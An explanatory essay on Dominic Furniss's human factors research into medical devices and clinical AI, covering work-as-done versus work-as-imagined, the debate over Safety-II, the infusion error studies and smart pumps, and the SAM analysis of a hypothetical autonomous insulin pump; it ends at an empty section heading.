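# Dominic Furniss on human factors and the safe use of AI in healthcare

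## Furniss's argument and the safety science behind it

Dominic Furniss is a British consultant in human factors (ergonomics), the study and design of work so that people, tools and surroundings function well together. With the safety researcher Mark Sujan and others, he argues that a hospital cannot judge a clinical AI system by testing its algorithm alone. They think the hospital should assess the work that the system becomes part of, which involves the nurses and doctors, the other equipment on the ward, the rules, the staffing and the patient.

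Furniss came to AI from work on medical devices. He earned an MSc and a PhD in human-computer interaction and human factors at University College London. He also worked there on ECLIPSE, a study of how hospitals give drugs by intravenous infusion and what errors occur, according to his biography on the website of Q, a British network for people who work to improve health care. He created DiCoT, a method for studying how a team and its equipment share the work of thinking. He is now a senior consultant at Human Reliability Associates, whose *Meet the team* page lists his consulting fields as the process industry and pharmaceutical manufacturing.

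Furniss's writing on clinical AI grew out of a project that he and Sujan, then both at the firm, ran with the intensive care unit of a teaching hospital in the English Midlands. Staff on the unit wanted to know how automated and autonomous technology could help them give infusions. The main statement of the argument appeared in 2019 in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*. According to its contributor note, Sujan, Furniss and two co-authors listed as KG and HG conceived the idea. KG and HG wrote the first draft, and Sujan wrote the later revisions, which all the authors reviewed and contributed to.

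Two other pieces are closer to his own voice. In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (2020), Furniss, Nelson and colleagues mapped how staff on the same unit give infusions. Furniss is first author, and he and Sujan led the analysis. The other piece is *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a Human Reliability blog post that he alone signed. However, Furniss explains in the acknowledgements that he supplied the framework, stories and expertise, that the AI model Claude helped to structure the argument, find gaps and draft the text, and that he then revised and approved the result. The post is undated but seems to have gone up between late November and mid-December 2025, since it comes shortly before Human Reliability's *The Railway Men of Bhopal*, whose reference list includes web pages consulted on 12 December of that year.

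### Why an accurate algorithm is not enough

The 2019 argument starts with how developers test their products. Developers want to show that the technology works, so the typical study compares a neural network with doctors on one narrow task, such as spotting skin cancer in a photograph or eye disease in a retinal scan, and the network often does better. Sujan, Furniss and their co-authors accepted those results but thought the evidence weak, because samples were often small, few trials followed patients forward in real care, and few outsiders checked the developers' figures. Independent checks did not always confirm the headline figures. An audit of 23 symptom checkers for the public found that they listed the correct diagnosis first in only about a third of the test cases.

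The authors expected AI systems to work alongside a clinical team much more often than they provide a whole service by themselves. Testing a system by itself therefore means testing it in a way that hospitals will seldom use it.

Calling this a fair test assumes that the machine takes over one piece of the work and leaves the rest unchanged. The authors regard that assumption as the basic fallacy about automation. Human factors researchers had encountered it in industry decades earlier. In a 1983 paper that Furniss returns to in the Human Reliability post, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation turns an operator into a monitor, and that people are poor at monitoring for rare events. Furniss adds that the problem is often too little work rather than too much. Someone who has watched a machine run well for months must suddenly work out what it has been doing and take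 over, perhaps with skills that have faded.

In a hospital, clinicians may rely on a system even when it is wrong or gives no warning, which researchers call automation bias. They may also lose track of what several machines are doing at once. If an AI system selects which images a radiographer sees, the radiographer gets less practice on the ordinary range. The 2019 paper describes a possible vicious circle here. Developers often train and validate their algorithms against human readings, so a decline in human skill would in time make those readings a less reliable standard. A unit that needs fewer nurses may also employ fewer, leaving nobody nearby for a patient to tell if they feel a needle come loose before a sensor detects it.

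Suppose a developer reports that its algorithm picks the same insulin dose as a panel of specialists in 96 of 100 recorded cases. The score shows that the doses are usually good when the data are complete and correct. It does not show whether a busy nurse would notice one of the four doses that differed, or what happens when a nurse gives the patient another drug by hand and nobody records it, so the algorithm does not account for it. Somebody also has to decide when the system should call for help, since an early alarm may be false and a late one leaves the patient in danger. They also have to decide whether the nurse who answers needs the last reading or the whole history of adjustments. Two hospitals could therefore get quite different results from the same algorithm.

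The 2019 paper contains no new experiment. It draws on studies of earlier medical decision-support software, and otherwise on aviation and self-driving cars, which the authors concede are not necessarily comparable with clinical systems. Its reasoning supports the claim that accuracy is insufficient evidence of safety, but not that accurate systems usually disappoint in practice. A good enough algorithm might prevent far more harm than poor integration causes. However, users will rely more heavily on a more reliable system, and may be less ready when it fails. Only measurement in use can show which effect is larger.

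### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Furniss's argument draws on safety science, which uses the term "sociotechnical system" for people, technology, tasks and organisation treated as one unit that produces an outcome together. On this view, an overdose results from how the nurse, the pump, the prescription chart and the staffing of that shift interacted, not from the nurse or the pump alone.

Resilience engineering is the branch of safety science that studies how complex systems adapt to keep working under varying conditions. In *Prologue Resilience Engineering Concepts*, Woods and Hollnagel describe it as a kind of safety management that helps people cope with complexity under pressure. They contrast it with the older assumption that an organisation stays safe as long as its people keep within prescribed limits. According to Furniss and colleagues, the approach changed because nobody can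 fully specify a complex system or predict everything it will do, so the people in it have to adapt for it to work at all. A resilience engineer therefore looks at how an organisation monitors, anticipates, responds and learns.

Researchers in the same school distinguish two ideas of safety, which the safety scientist Erik Hollnagel named Safety-I and Safety-II. Safety-I means preventing what goes wrong by finding faults and fixing them so that they don't recur. Safety-II means understanding and supporting what goes right. Its followers study ordinary days as well as accidents because they think success and failure both come from the small adjustments that staff make all the time. These everyday differences in how people do a task are called performance variability.

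The last pair of terms matters most for AI. Work-as-imagined is the job as rules and designers describe it, while work-as-done is the job as staff carry it out. In the Human Reliability post, Furniss illustrates the difference with an example from research on AI in intensive care. Nurses sometimes gave a drug that no doctor had prescribed. Hospital rules forbade this, but it happened when the need was urgent and no doctor was free. An experienced nurse might judge that waiting was the greater risk, particularly if the drug was mild or the patient was already receiving it. The 2020 study gives more detail. A doctor treating a patient may order a drug aloud and write it up afterwards, or a nurse may continue an infusion that is about to run out, expecting an order to follow. Either way, someone must remember to complete the paperwork later.

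A designer who knew only the official rules would naturally build a system that blocks any drug without a written prescription. Furniss and colleagues warn that this could be disastrous in an urgent case. They proposed a better system, which would let the nurse record that the drug is unprescribed and immediately alert a doctor to review and authorise it. The nurses told them that this could not be built, because they expected managers who learned that nurses were giving unprescribed drugs to ban the practice rather than accommodate it.

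This is good evidence that written rules can mislead a designer, but weaker evidence about hospitals in general, because the 2020 study covered a single 20-bed unit. Its authors also acknowledge that they could have consulted more people. The clinician most closely involved was the nurse on the team. The study did not establish whether the nurses' practice was safe.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks Safety-II is a poor guide to that kind of question. *Safety-III*, her 2026 criticism, first argues that the terms "go right" and "go wrong" are too vague for science or engineering. Patients enjoying their hospital meals counts as something going right, and so does a rise in profit after staff cuts that may well make care less safe. If "going right" just means that no adverse event occurs, then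 Hollnagel's claim that it matters more for things to go right than for things not to go wrong becomes a truism.

She also argues that Safety-I, described as an approach that only reacts to accidents, was never the prevailing practice in any industry. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments before anyone catches an infection. Safety engineers have long tried to anticipate harm and valued people for their flexibility. In her view, proponents of Safety-II therefore take credit for old practices and contrast them with a straw man.

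Furniss's most serious point is that past success is weak evidence of safety. Operators had used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with gradual changes in how they used it, caused a massive overdose in a patient. The earlier treatments had shown only that the machine was safe under the conditions met so far. When people skip a step and nothing bad happens, they conclude that the step was unnecessary, and they may not discover the limit of safe behaviour until they have crossed it.

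Leveson would start instead from hazards, the states of a system that can lead to a loss. She would have engineers work out how each hazard could arise and then design it away if they can. In her hospital example, nobody can join the wrong tubes if the connectors for drugs, oxygen and liquid food have different shapes, whereas a policy of telling staff to be careful will only make the mistake less common. Her last preference is to catch a wrong connection before it does serious harm, though she would provide for that too.

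Leveson and Furniss still agree on a good deal. Leveson accepts that people usually vary their work for very good reasons, and she wants the whole sociotechnical system designed so that they can do so safely. Staff can rescue a situation only if they can tell that something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and have a way to intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the operators were highly trained and tried to adapt, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment they needed in the basement.

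Furniss had already conceded part of the case in the 2020 study, where he and his colleagues wrote that the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II "might be an oversimplification but is still useful". They observed that many conventional safety projects already address several weaknesses at once rather than looking for a single root cause. They left out failure modes, the standard lists of ways in which a step can go wrong, because they feared that using them would return the analysis to find-and-fix thinking. They said failure modes were still important and part of the whole picture.

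That partly answers the complaints about vague terms and bad history, but not the one about success. The 2020 authors deliberately put off judging whether an adjustment was wanted so that they could first understand why staff made it. This is a sensible way to find out what happens on a ward, but somebody has to make the judgement eventually, and the fact that unprescribed drugs have so far hurt no one on a unit doesn't show that the practice is safe. Leveson seems right about this. But the remedy the researchers had in mind, a recorded exception with an immediate alert to a doctor, is close to her recommendation to allow justified departures from a rule and control when they happen. The two camps differ over what to study first, but they give the same answer to the narrower question of whether a hospital can assess an AI system apart from the work around it.

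By 2025 Furniss was using failure analysis on AI himself. In the Human Reliability post he proposes that analysts first find out how staff do the work, then list each step of the new arrangement and the person or AI system responsible for it, and then look for three kinds of failure. The first kind is errors by the AI, such as plausible falsehoods. He had heard of a system that searched incident data and returned hundreds of reports about glass, when they only mentioned equipment with glass parts. The second kind arises between the AI and its users, who may stop paying attention, misunderstand what the system is doing, or invent ways around its safeguards. The third kind comes from the design of the whole arrangement and includes systems built for work-as-imagined, for which his example is the intensive care nurses. Analysts can list the failures of a practice only if staff are willing to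 describe it, so Furniss wants analysts to ask whether people in the organisation can talk openly about how they work, along with the usual questions about training and time pressure.

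## What observation on hospital wards showed about medical devices

Furniss advises analysts of AI to begin by finding out how staff do the work. He did this himself for years, watching hospital staff use blood glucose meters and infusion pumps. Much of this fieldwork drew on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking at work extends across people, artefacts and surroundings rather than happening in one person's head.

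Edwin Hutchins and his colleagues developed the theory in the late 1980s. One of his cases was the bridge of a large ship. The crew work out the ship's position by passing information between people, instruments and charts, so a psychologist who studied only the captain would miss most of the reasoning.

### DiCoT and its layers

The theory was hard to apply because it didn't include a list of features for researchers to look for. Furniss's method, DiCoT (Distributed Cognition for Teamwork), adds some structure. An analyst watches and interviews people at work, then builds five models of what they do. The information flow model describes how information moves and changes form during a task. The artefact model covers the tools people use and how these help or hinder thinking. For example, a healthcare assistant who writes down bed numbers before a round has moved part of the job from memory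 to paper. The physical model covers the layout of the workplace, the social model covers who does what, and the evolutionary model describes how the arrangement came about.

In *Exploring medical device design and use through layers of Distributed Cognition* (2015), Furniss, Masci and colleagues added concentric layers to the method and called the result DiCoT-CL. The analyst puts the device and its user at the centre and then examines each of the five models at increasing distances from them. One reason to separate the layers is that staff often blame the wrong one for a problem. On a ward Furniss had studied earlier, staff blamed the manufacturer for the constant alarms on their infusion pumps, but the hospital's management had chosen the alarm settings.

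For a blood glucose meter, the layers looked like this:

| Model | Inner layer | Middle layer | Outer layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | One reading | A round of readings | Training, policy, settings, monitoring of the data |
| Artefact | Meter and docking station | Carrying case | Trolley |
| Physical | Bedside | Ward | Hospital |
| Social | Patient and healthcare assistant | Nurses | Diabetes specialist nurses and biochemists |
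| Evolutionary | Seconds and minutes | Hours and days | Weeks, months and years |

The team noticed the layers during the analysis and then completed the grid, so some of the framework sorts findings they already had. They say that the evolutionary row did little to guide what they observed, and concede that somebody could reach the same insights without the framework. It works best as a checklist to keep an analyst from looking only at the screen and buttons.

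### A glucose meter on a cancer ward

The meter had just arrived on the 24-bed oncology ward of a London teaching hospital. Furniss spent about 150 hours there, over 11 days and 4 nights, and accompanied staff through 26 episodes of blood glucose monitoring. Paolo Masci, a computer scientist, built formal models of the device and compared its manual with what Furniss had seen. Furniss and Masci also drew on interviews with a diabetes specialist nurse and a biochemist who worked with the meter's data.

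The meter measured the glucose in a drop of blood from the patient's finger. Unlike the ward's previous model, it had a barcode scanner, and staff had to identify themselves and the patient before each test. It also sent its readings to a central database, where specialists could look for patients who needed help and for faulty meters.

The meter would not run a test without a patient number, and staff worried about what they would do if a visitor collapsed. The specialist nurse and the biochemist said that nurses should know they could enter 2222 or 9999 instead. Staff in the emergency department used the same meter and often entered these codes, because they treat people who do not yet have a number. Many staff on the oncology ward had never learned the codes, so they might not have been able to test someone without a number in an emergency.

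The meter also locked users out if nobody had run a quality control check in the past 24 hours. The specialists who oversaw the meter had chosen not to switch on an emergency override described in the manual, but staff blamed the design.

A third problem came from the layout of the ward. Furniss saw a healthcare assistant use three test strips for one reading because he applied the blood before the meter was ready, which it showed with a small picture of a drip on the screen. The assistant normally prepared the meter next to the patient, but this patient was in a side room, where infection control meant preparing it outside the door, and this disrupted his routine.

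The meter could have passed a bench test, which would have compared its readings with known glucose levels, while all these problems remained. A good usability test might well have caught the easily overlooked drip symbol. But it would almost certainly have missed that one department knew the codes and another did not, or that this hospital had left the override off, because neither was a property of the meter.

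Furniss and colleagues proposed mostly small fixes, such as an emergency button to replace the codes and a large countdown to replace the symbol. They did not measure how often the problems delayed a test or whether any patient came to harm. They accepted that a detailed account of one device on one ward is hard to generalise.

In 2014, Ann Blandford, Furniss and Charles Vincent argued that people concerned with device safety should learn more from work-as-done, and should ask whether a design is suitable and fits the way people use it. *How external and internal resources influence user action*, a later interview study about infusion devices, quotes their phrase "fitness for purpose" for what these questions should establish. The glucose meter shows why a manufacturer cannot establish this alone.

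### Errors and broken rules in 2,008 infusions

Furniss worked at University College London on ECLIPSE, an infusion study that Blandford led. Because it covered more than one ward, it was large enough to count some of these mismatches and so help show how common they are. The final report to its public funder is Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2020), *Intravenous infusion practices across England and their impact on patient safety*.

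The study covered 16 NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. At each trust, two observers, usually a nurse and a pharmacist who worked there, checked running infusions against the prescription and the local rules. Between April 2015 and December 2016 they collected data on 2,008 infusions for 1,326 patients. The team separated errors from discrepancies, which were departures from the prescription or the rules that the observers did not regard as errors and thought unlikely to harm anyone.

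The team found at least one error in 11.5% of infusions and at least one discrepancy in 53%. Only 23 errors, or 1.1% of infusions, were potentially harmful. In the worst case, staff had mixed the antibiotic vancomycin at twice the right concentration, and it was running too fast. The patient complained of pain and had red lumps along the arm. The team thought none of the errors was likely to prolong a hospital stay or cause lasting harm.

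In *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Lyons and colleagues (2018) looked more closely at the labels, records and identity wristbands for the same infusions. Staff had departed from local policy in at least one way in 47.9% of the infusions. The figure was 9.9% at one trust and 100% at another.

The trusts' different rules help explain the tenfold difference, so it does not measure how careless their nurses were. The second trust's policy told nurses to write the time and date on every infusion line, and nobody did. Eight other trusts had no general rule about labelling lines, so an unlabelled line there did not break one. The trust with the most demanding rule required the drug's name and strength, the diluent, the patient's name, the expiry time and several other details on each line, and 83.5% of its infusions did not comply. In focus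 groups, nurses elsewhere objected to writing a batch number on a bag they would throw away 20 minutes later. At one trust, even the observers did not find a labelling rule until they had nearly finished, because it was in a separate policy on cannulas.

Staff could also read the same policy differently. Pharmacists at one trust intended the second signature on an infusion to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. The nurses thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. A manager who relied on that signature might have believed that staff were checking the pump when they were not.

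Harmful errors were rare, but Furniss and colleagues do not conclude that most of this rule-breaking was safe. Like Leveson, they do not take the absence of harm as proof of safety. On one ward, observers found a 1,000 mg bottle of paracetamol running into a patient whose prescription was for 675 mg. The nurse had removed the excess beforehand, so the dose was correct, but no label recorded this. They imagine a nurse who instead hangs a full bottle, meaning to stop it early, and an agency nurse who then lets it finish, as staff would elsewhere.

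### Why smart pumps made little difference

A smart pump is an infusion pump with a drug library and dose limits. If a nurse enters a rate outside the limits for a drug, the pump gives a warning or refuses to run. Safety experts had widely recommended these pumps, and 11 of the 16 trusts used them somewhere, but nobody had studied their effect in England. Blandford and colleagues found errors in 10.3% of the 640 infusions given through smart pumps and in 10.8% of those given through pumps with no smart features switched on. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

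Part of the explanation is that the safeguard was often not operating. Nurses had used the drug library for only 356 of the 640 infusions. For 215, the drug was not in the library, and for another 67 it was there but the nurse had not selected it. In later fieldwork at five of the hospitals, shaped partly by distributed cognition and DiCoT, researchers saw that some staff who could not find a drug chose an entry called "drug X" and set the rate by hand, which bypassed the limits. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, recommends in its *Investigation report* that the safety case for a smart pump specify how to control changes to its drug library.

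The drug library's check is also limited because it contains the usual range for a drug but not the dose ordered for the patient. A rate that is normal for the drug but wrong for the patient gets through. A pharmacist and a nurse on the team reviewed 157 errors in infusions given without a smart pump. They thought a standalone smart pump might have prevented two of them, and a pump that took its settings from the electronic prescription might have prevented a further 80. Outside experts on drug libraries were more optimistic. In a sample of 33 errors with traditional pumps, they thought a well-configured smart pump would have prevented 73%, while the team estimated 48%, and only if the pump was connected to the prescription. Many of the outside experts were still at an early stage of introducing smart pumps in their own hospitals.

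Sometimes the smart pump contributed to the error. In two cases, nurses gave an antibiotic over an hour instead of the recommended 30 minutes because the pump's drug library did not allow the shorter time.

The finding of little effect needs some caution because the study did not assign pumps to wards at random. The trusts with smart pumps probably had stricter labelling rules and may have differed in other ways too. The study also found only 23 potentially harmful errors, too few to show whether smart pumps prevent rare disasters. The team therefore examined 11 years of national incident reports and found 123 pump incidents that the reporters had classed as moderate harm or worse. The team judged that a standalone smart pump might have prevented up to a third of these.

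But eight of the reports seemed to involve a smart pump already, and in seven of these the pump had contributed to the error, usually because someone chose the wrong entry in the library. In another case, staff entered 9.6 mg of the heart drug dopamine instead of 96 mg. The pump ran at ten times the intended rate without sounding an alarm, and the patient needed cardiac massage. Hospitals report incidents too inconsistently for either figure to be used as a rate. Still, it is quite possible that smart pumps prevent some serious accidents but leave the everyday error rate largely unchanged.

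The team began by asking whether smart pumps were safer and ended up asking how pumps, policies and staff adapt to one another. They concluded that hospitals would have to do considerable work to fit the pumps and their working practices together. Furniss declared that he received personal fees during the study from Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps, though the results were not especially favourable to smart pumps.

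### Linking the pump to the prescription

If a standalone pump lacks the prescription, the natural remedy is to connect the two. In *The devil is in the detail*, Furniss, Dean Franklin and Blandford (2019) studied an intensive care unit that had connected them for record-keeping. They observed the unit for 37 hours, watched staff give 23 infusions and interviewed two managers. They used DiCoT to trace how information moved between people and machines.

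The unit linked each smart pump to its electronic prescribing and administration system. Staff could then see in real time how fast a drug was running, how much the patient had received, and any bolus (a small amount given over a short time). The authors call this a closed-loop documentation system. It recorded what each pump delivered but did not determine the dose.

This made it easier to monitor what a patient was receiving. However, Furniss and colleagues found that the system also compromised safety by introducing new risks that staff had to manage at the bedside and across the unit. Such a risk can arise in the mapping step. *Defining electronic-prescribing and infusion-related medication errors in paediatric intensive care* describes a similar link at a children's hospital in Dublin, where nurses had to assign each pump to its order by hand. If a nurse picked the wrong order, the system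 would record one drug's flow under another drug's name, and a doctor reading the screen away from the bedside would have little reason to doubt it.

An observational study of 23 infusions on one unit, with no comparison group, cannot show whether the gains outweighed the new risks. Counting errors before and after might not show this either. *The Effect of Standard Concentration Infusions on Medication Errors*, a review of a different safety measure, describes a study in which the rate of prescribing errors rose after the change, which the researchers attributed to better detection. A pump that records everything could also raise the error count by revealing departures that a handwritten chart did not show.

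### From pumps and meters to AI

None of these devices learned from data. When something went wrong, an investigator could often trace it to a setting, a missing library entry or a symbol that was too small. An algorithm trained on patient records may produce a wrong answer that nobody specified and that looks just like its correct answers. Watching nurses use a glucose meter gives little idea of how they would respond to such an error.

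Sujan, Furniss and their colleagues do not claim distributed cognition as a foundation for their main papers on clinical AI either. They draw openly on resilience engineering and task analysis and never name the older theory. Furniss does take the same approach as in his research on medical devices, treating a workaround as evidence about the design before he treats it as misconduct.

The findings from the ward studies apply best to AI where the problem did not come from the device's calculations. An AI system will also need to identify the patient correctly. Someone in the hospital will choose its settings, and only some staff will know how to handle exceptions. The misunderstanding about the second signature seems especially relevant. A hospital might require a nurse to approve every dose an AI system recommends, and the nurse might think approval means much less than the hospital assumes.

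The smart pump result is harder to apply to AI. It is a good reason to doubt that a sensible safeguard will work as intended on a ward. But the pumps missed many errors because they had no access to the prescription, and an AI system that could read the whole patient record might catch those errors. Observation can identify where such a system is likely to fail and what a trial should measure. To find out whether patients are better off, researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without the system.

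## Analysing an autonomous infusion pump before it exists

A hospital cannot run such a comparison on a device that nobody has built. Furniss and Sujan wanted to know how much they could learn beforehand, and from 2018 they studied this in a project called SAM (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems). Human Reliability Associates worked on the project with NHS Digital, then the health service's national IT body, and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the University of York and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, funded it.

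The team originally meant to try existing safety methods on a prototype running on simulated data, according to the Health Research Authority's public summary of the ethics application, *Safety assurance of autonomous IV medication management systems (SAM)*. A research ethics committee gave the application an unfavourable opinion in November 2018, and the summary does not include a reason. The team's published analyses concern a pump described on paper. The team studied the ward as a service improvement exercise, with the hospital's approval.

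### The pump in the scenario

In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2020), Sujan, Furniss and colleagues adapted a scale that the Society of Automotive Engineers drew up for cars, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). They put current smart pumps at level 2 because they automate some checks, such as identifying the drug and the patient. At level 5, an autonomous infusion pump starts from a clinical guideline and then adjusts the dose itself based on the patient's measured response.

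The patient in the scenario is 68, has type 2 diabetes and has developed sepsis after pneumonia. Controlling their blood sugar requires intravenous insulin. At present, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programs the pump, reads the blood sugar results and changes the rate when the protocol requires it. With the level 5 pump, barcodes identify the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe. If they match, the pump programs itself without final human confirmation. A device in a central vein measures blood sugar continuously, and the pump calculates how much insulin this patient needs and changes the rate in advance, within programmed limits.

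The pump described as "level 5" is closer to level 3 on the original scale, because it returns control to a nurse when it cannot cope, while a level 5 car would never need a driver. Insulin is also a fairly easy case. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a SAM interview study without Furniss, that they chose it partly because its protocol is reasonably straightforward. None of the 26 patients, staff, developers and regulators they interviewed opposed AI in general. But one patient said that people tend to accept whatever the NHS proposes because they trust it, so developers may not learn much about safety from patients' acceptance.

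The pump was well ahead of practice. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) found no healthcare system then making informed decisions autonomously in complex environments. Hospital pharmacies have also moved towards autonomy more slowly than its advocates expected, according to Pharmacy Times' *Building the Autonomous Pharmacy* (2026).

### Mapping the ward with FRAM

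Before asking what the autonomous pump would change, the team used Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to describe how staff gave infusions without it. An analyst using FRAM lists the things a system does, called functions, and describes each one by six aspects. If the function is starting an insulin infusion, the input is the order that triggers it and the output is insulin flowing at the chosen rate. A working line into the vein is a precondition. The pump, the syringe and the nurse are resources, the protocol is a control, and time covers matters such as how soon the patient needs the drug.

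The output of one function can feed into any of the other aspects of the next, so variation in one task affects others. For example, a busy doctor gives an order aloud, the nurse works from memory, and the colleague who should check the dose cannot leave another patient. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they may produce what Hollnagel calls functional resonance, in which small variations reinforce one another and have a disproportionately large effect.

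Furniss and colleagues built their model of the intensive care unit in roughly monthly meetings and workshops from September 2018 to May 2019. They walked through the process twice, and the clinicians demonstrated the pumps and IT systems to the rest of the team. The finished model had 38 functions. Drug preparation varied little because the unit bought its high-risk infusions, including insulin, ready-made. Prescribing, the order in which patients got their drugs, and double checking varied widely.

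Prescriptions could be written or spoken, and sometimes lacked details. A nurse who noticed a gap would weigh how much it mattered against the trouble of finding the doctor.

Setting priorities was hard because a very sick patient may need 10 to 20 infusions and have too few lines for them, and some drugs cannot share a line. Nurses might give a short infusion before a more critical one, run a drug faster than normal, or use a site with early signs of infection because delay seemed worse. A jump in blood sugar could make insulin urgent. A pump that calculated every insulin dose perfectly would still need a nurse to find a line for the insulin.

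The rules also required a second nurse to check each infusion before it started. Nurses sometimes skipped the check, did it afterwards, or did it together rather than independently. They were more careful if the drug was risky or the colleague was new. One reason they didn't always follow the rule was that staying with their own patient conflicted with going to check somebody else's infusion. The barcodes in the scenario would ease that conflict, but nurses could lose the chance that checking together gave them to see how a colleague was coping and look at the patient.

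All seven authors were both investigators and participants, so the map records what a small team knew and agreed about its own unit. It is good evidence that these variations occur there and that staff have reasons for them, but it does not show how often they occur. Nurses outside the team might have described the work differently.

### A drug given before its prescription

The most awkward of these variations for a designer is a nurse giving a drug before anyone has prescribed it. Suppose a low-risk infusion is about to run out at night, the patient still needs it, and the doctor has gone to an emergency on another ward. An experienced nurse may well continue the infusion, write the dose in the notes and ask the doctor for a prescription later. In FRAM's terms, the nurse has kept one function going by adding another, following up the prescription.

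If a pump will not start without an electronic prescription, a nurse can no longer choose to give the drug without one, even though the patient may still need it. The nurse can let the drug stop, leave the bedside to look for a doctor, or fetch an older pump. With the older pump the patient gets the drug, but the new system has no record of it.

A missing record could be dangerous with an autonomous pump, as the 2019 paper had warned. A nurse might treat a low reading by giving glucose by hand and not record it. The insulin pump would then detect rising blood sugar, calculate that the patient needs more insulin than expected and increase the rate. Once the glucose wore off, the patient would be getting too much insulin, although the algorithm had responded correctly to the data it had.

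Sujan and colleagues proposed a pump that normally requires an electronic order but has a manual override. In their example, a nurse sees that a patient will probably need insulin, finds the doctor and gets a spoken order. The nurse then overrides the pump. Because the spoken order creates the extra job of reminding the doctor to complete the electronic one, the system sends the reminders.

This is easier to accept than the recorded exception in Furniss's Human Reliability post, because a doctor has already agreed to the drug. In the post, the nurse acts without any order, and the nurses expected managers to ban that.

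Managers would have some reason to refuse. An override builds a breach of the rules into the equipment, and nurses may break the rules more often if they only have to press a button. Doctors who receive many reminders may approve them without looking. Insulin is also not a mild drug, and the nurses' own justification depended on the drug being mild or already running.

But the existing rule had not stopped the practice, and a hospital cannot count how often it happens if it is kept secret. A log of overrides would help show whether nurses were cutting corners or the unit had too few doctors at night. The objection seems right about a single override for every drug, but it is much weaker against one that lets a nurse briefly continue an existing infusion while the system calls a doctor. Even then, the hospital would have to promise in advance not to punish nurses for using it, or they would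 probably go back to the older pump.

### What FRAM, SHERPA and a bow-tie each reveal

FRAM helped explain why the nurse acts, but the team had deliberately left out how the action could fail. It used SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, to identify those failures. David Embrey introduced the method in 1986. An analyst breaks a task into steps and sorts them into types, such as actions, checks and selections, each with a standard list of possible errors. An action, for example, can come at the wrong time, go too far or involve the wrong object. For each error, the analyst records the consequences, whether a later step could correct it, how likely and how serious it is, and what might prevent it. The ratings of likelihood and seriousness are judgements, not measured error rates. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, which applied the method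 outside hospitals, seven participants rated both as low, medium or high over three focus groups.

SAM's third method was NHS Digital's SMART approach, whose software produced the map of how the ward would work with the new pump. Analysts often study a hazard with a bow-tie diagram, which places one dangerous event, such as a severe fall in blood sugar, between its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They mark the barriers that should interrupt each path.

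Each method would show something different about a nurse who starts insulin on a spoken order. FRAM would connect the order to the doctor's workload, the delayed check and the paperwork that has to follow. With SHERPA, an analyst would ask whether the nurse might mishear the dose or pick up the wrong syringe, and whether anyone would notice. A bow-tie would show which barriers remain without a written prescription, such as the pump's limits, the blood sugar sensor and the nurse's hourly check. The bow-tie probably gives a designer the clearest list of barriers, but it can make them look independent. A staff shortage on a busy night could weaken several at once, and FRAM is better at showing that.

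SAM cannot show which method works best. The same three clinicians supplied much of the information for FRAM and SHERPA, so something they worked out in one exercise could turn up in the other. The teams also used the methods with different aims. A difference in the findings might therefore come from the people or their instructions rather than the methods.

### Handover, situation awareness and supervision

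Sujan and colleagues used the SHERPA analysis, the map of the future process and interviews with 10 more clinicians to draw up a set of requirements for the pump's design. Many of these concern handover, the passing of control and information between people, or between an AI system and a person. A designer has to decide when the pump should hand over, to whom, what information it should provide and how.

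In their example, the pump predicts that it will not be able to control the patient's blood sugar and raises an alert, so the nurse has time to prepare. The nurse can see the reason for the alert, the history of insulin doses and a forecast. An audible alarm would reach a nurse at the bedside, while a doctor elsewhere might need a text message. Since a patient may be on many infusions, one more alarm could easily be missed. They suggest borrowing from industrial control rooms, where engineers rank alarms by priority so that operators are not overwhelmed.

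They also cite research on self-driving cars in which drivers needed up to 8 seconds to take back full control, long enough to travel over 200 metres on a motorway. Blood sugar changes more slowly than traffic, so a nurse would usually have longer to take over, but may have more to catch up on, such as hours of dose changes and whatever else the patient has received.

All of this assumes that the pump can detect its own difficulty, but in another of their examples it cannot. A patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual, and the pump, which has treated such patients successfully before, does not detect this. It raises no alert because nothing in its calculations is wrong. Furniss and his co-authors suggest designing the pump to explain its decisions and training nurses to look for its typical mistakes, though they concede that the evidence for such remedies is far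 from clear.

A nurse needs situation awareness to notice such a mistake, which means understanding what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In the University of York's *Optimising the machine and the human* (2020), Sujan gives the example of a patient who looks paler than normal. A nurse who sees this might question the insulin dose, but the pump has no access to this sign. If the hospital uses the time the pump saves to give nurses tasks elsewhere, they may miss the sign too.

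Supervising a pump also requires different knowledge from operating one. A nurse who loads a syringe and programs a rate needs to know the controls, while a supervisor needs to know when to doubt the pump's decisions. In one example, the pump calculates a 70% chance that the patient should move to a different insulin scale and a 30% chance that the current one is right. It switches scales and displays an "uncertainty marker", which is useful only if the nurse knows what to check and has time to do it. Nurses might soon ignore these markers if one patient has several such pumps.

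These demands reappear in the project's six recommendations, published in the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*. The team wanted developers to design for handover, situation awareness and performance variability, and to consider how the technology affects patients and their relationship with clinicians. Analysts should look for hazards across the whole clinical system. Staff should have training that maintains their core skills and covers the limits of AI, and hospitals should consider specialist AI roles. Regulators should promote existing good practice and establish an integrated framework for AI safety. The specialist roles are in slight tension with Sujan's worry, in the York article, that clinicians might end up caring for AI instead of people.

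The recommendations did not quickly change the field. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, still describe safety assurance as often narrow and driven by technology, though two of the three had worked on SAM, so they were not neutral.

### Extending SHERPA to AI agents

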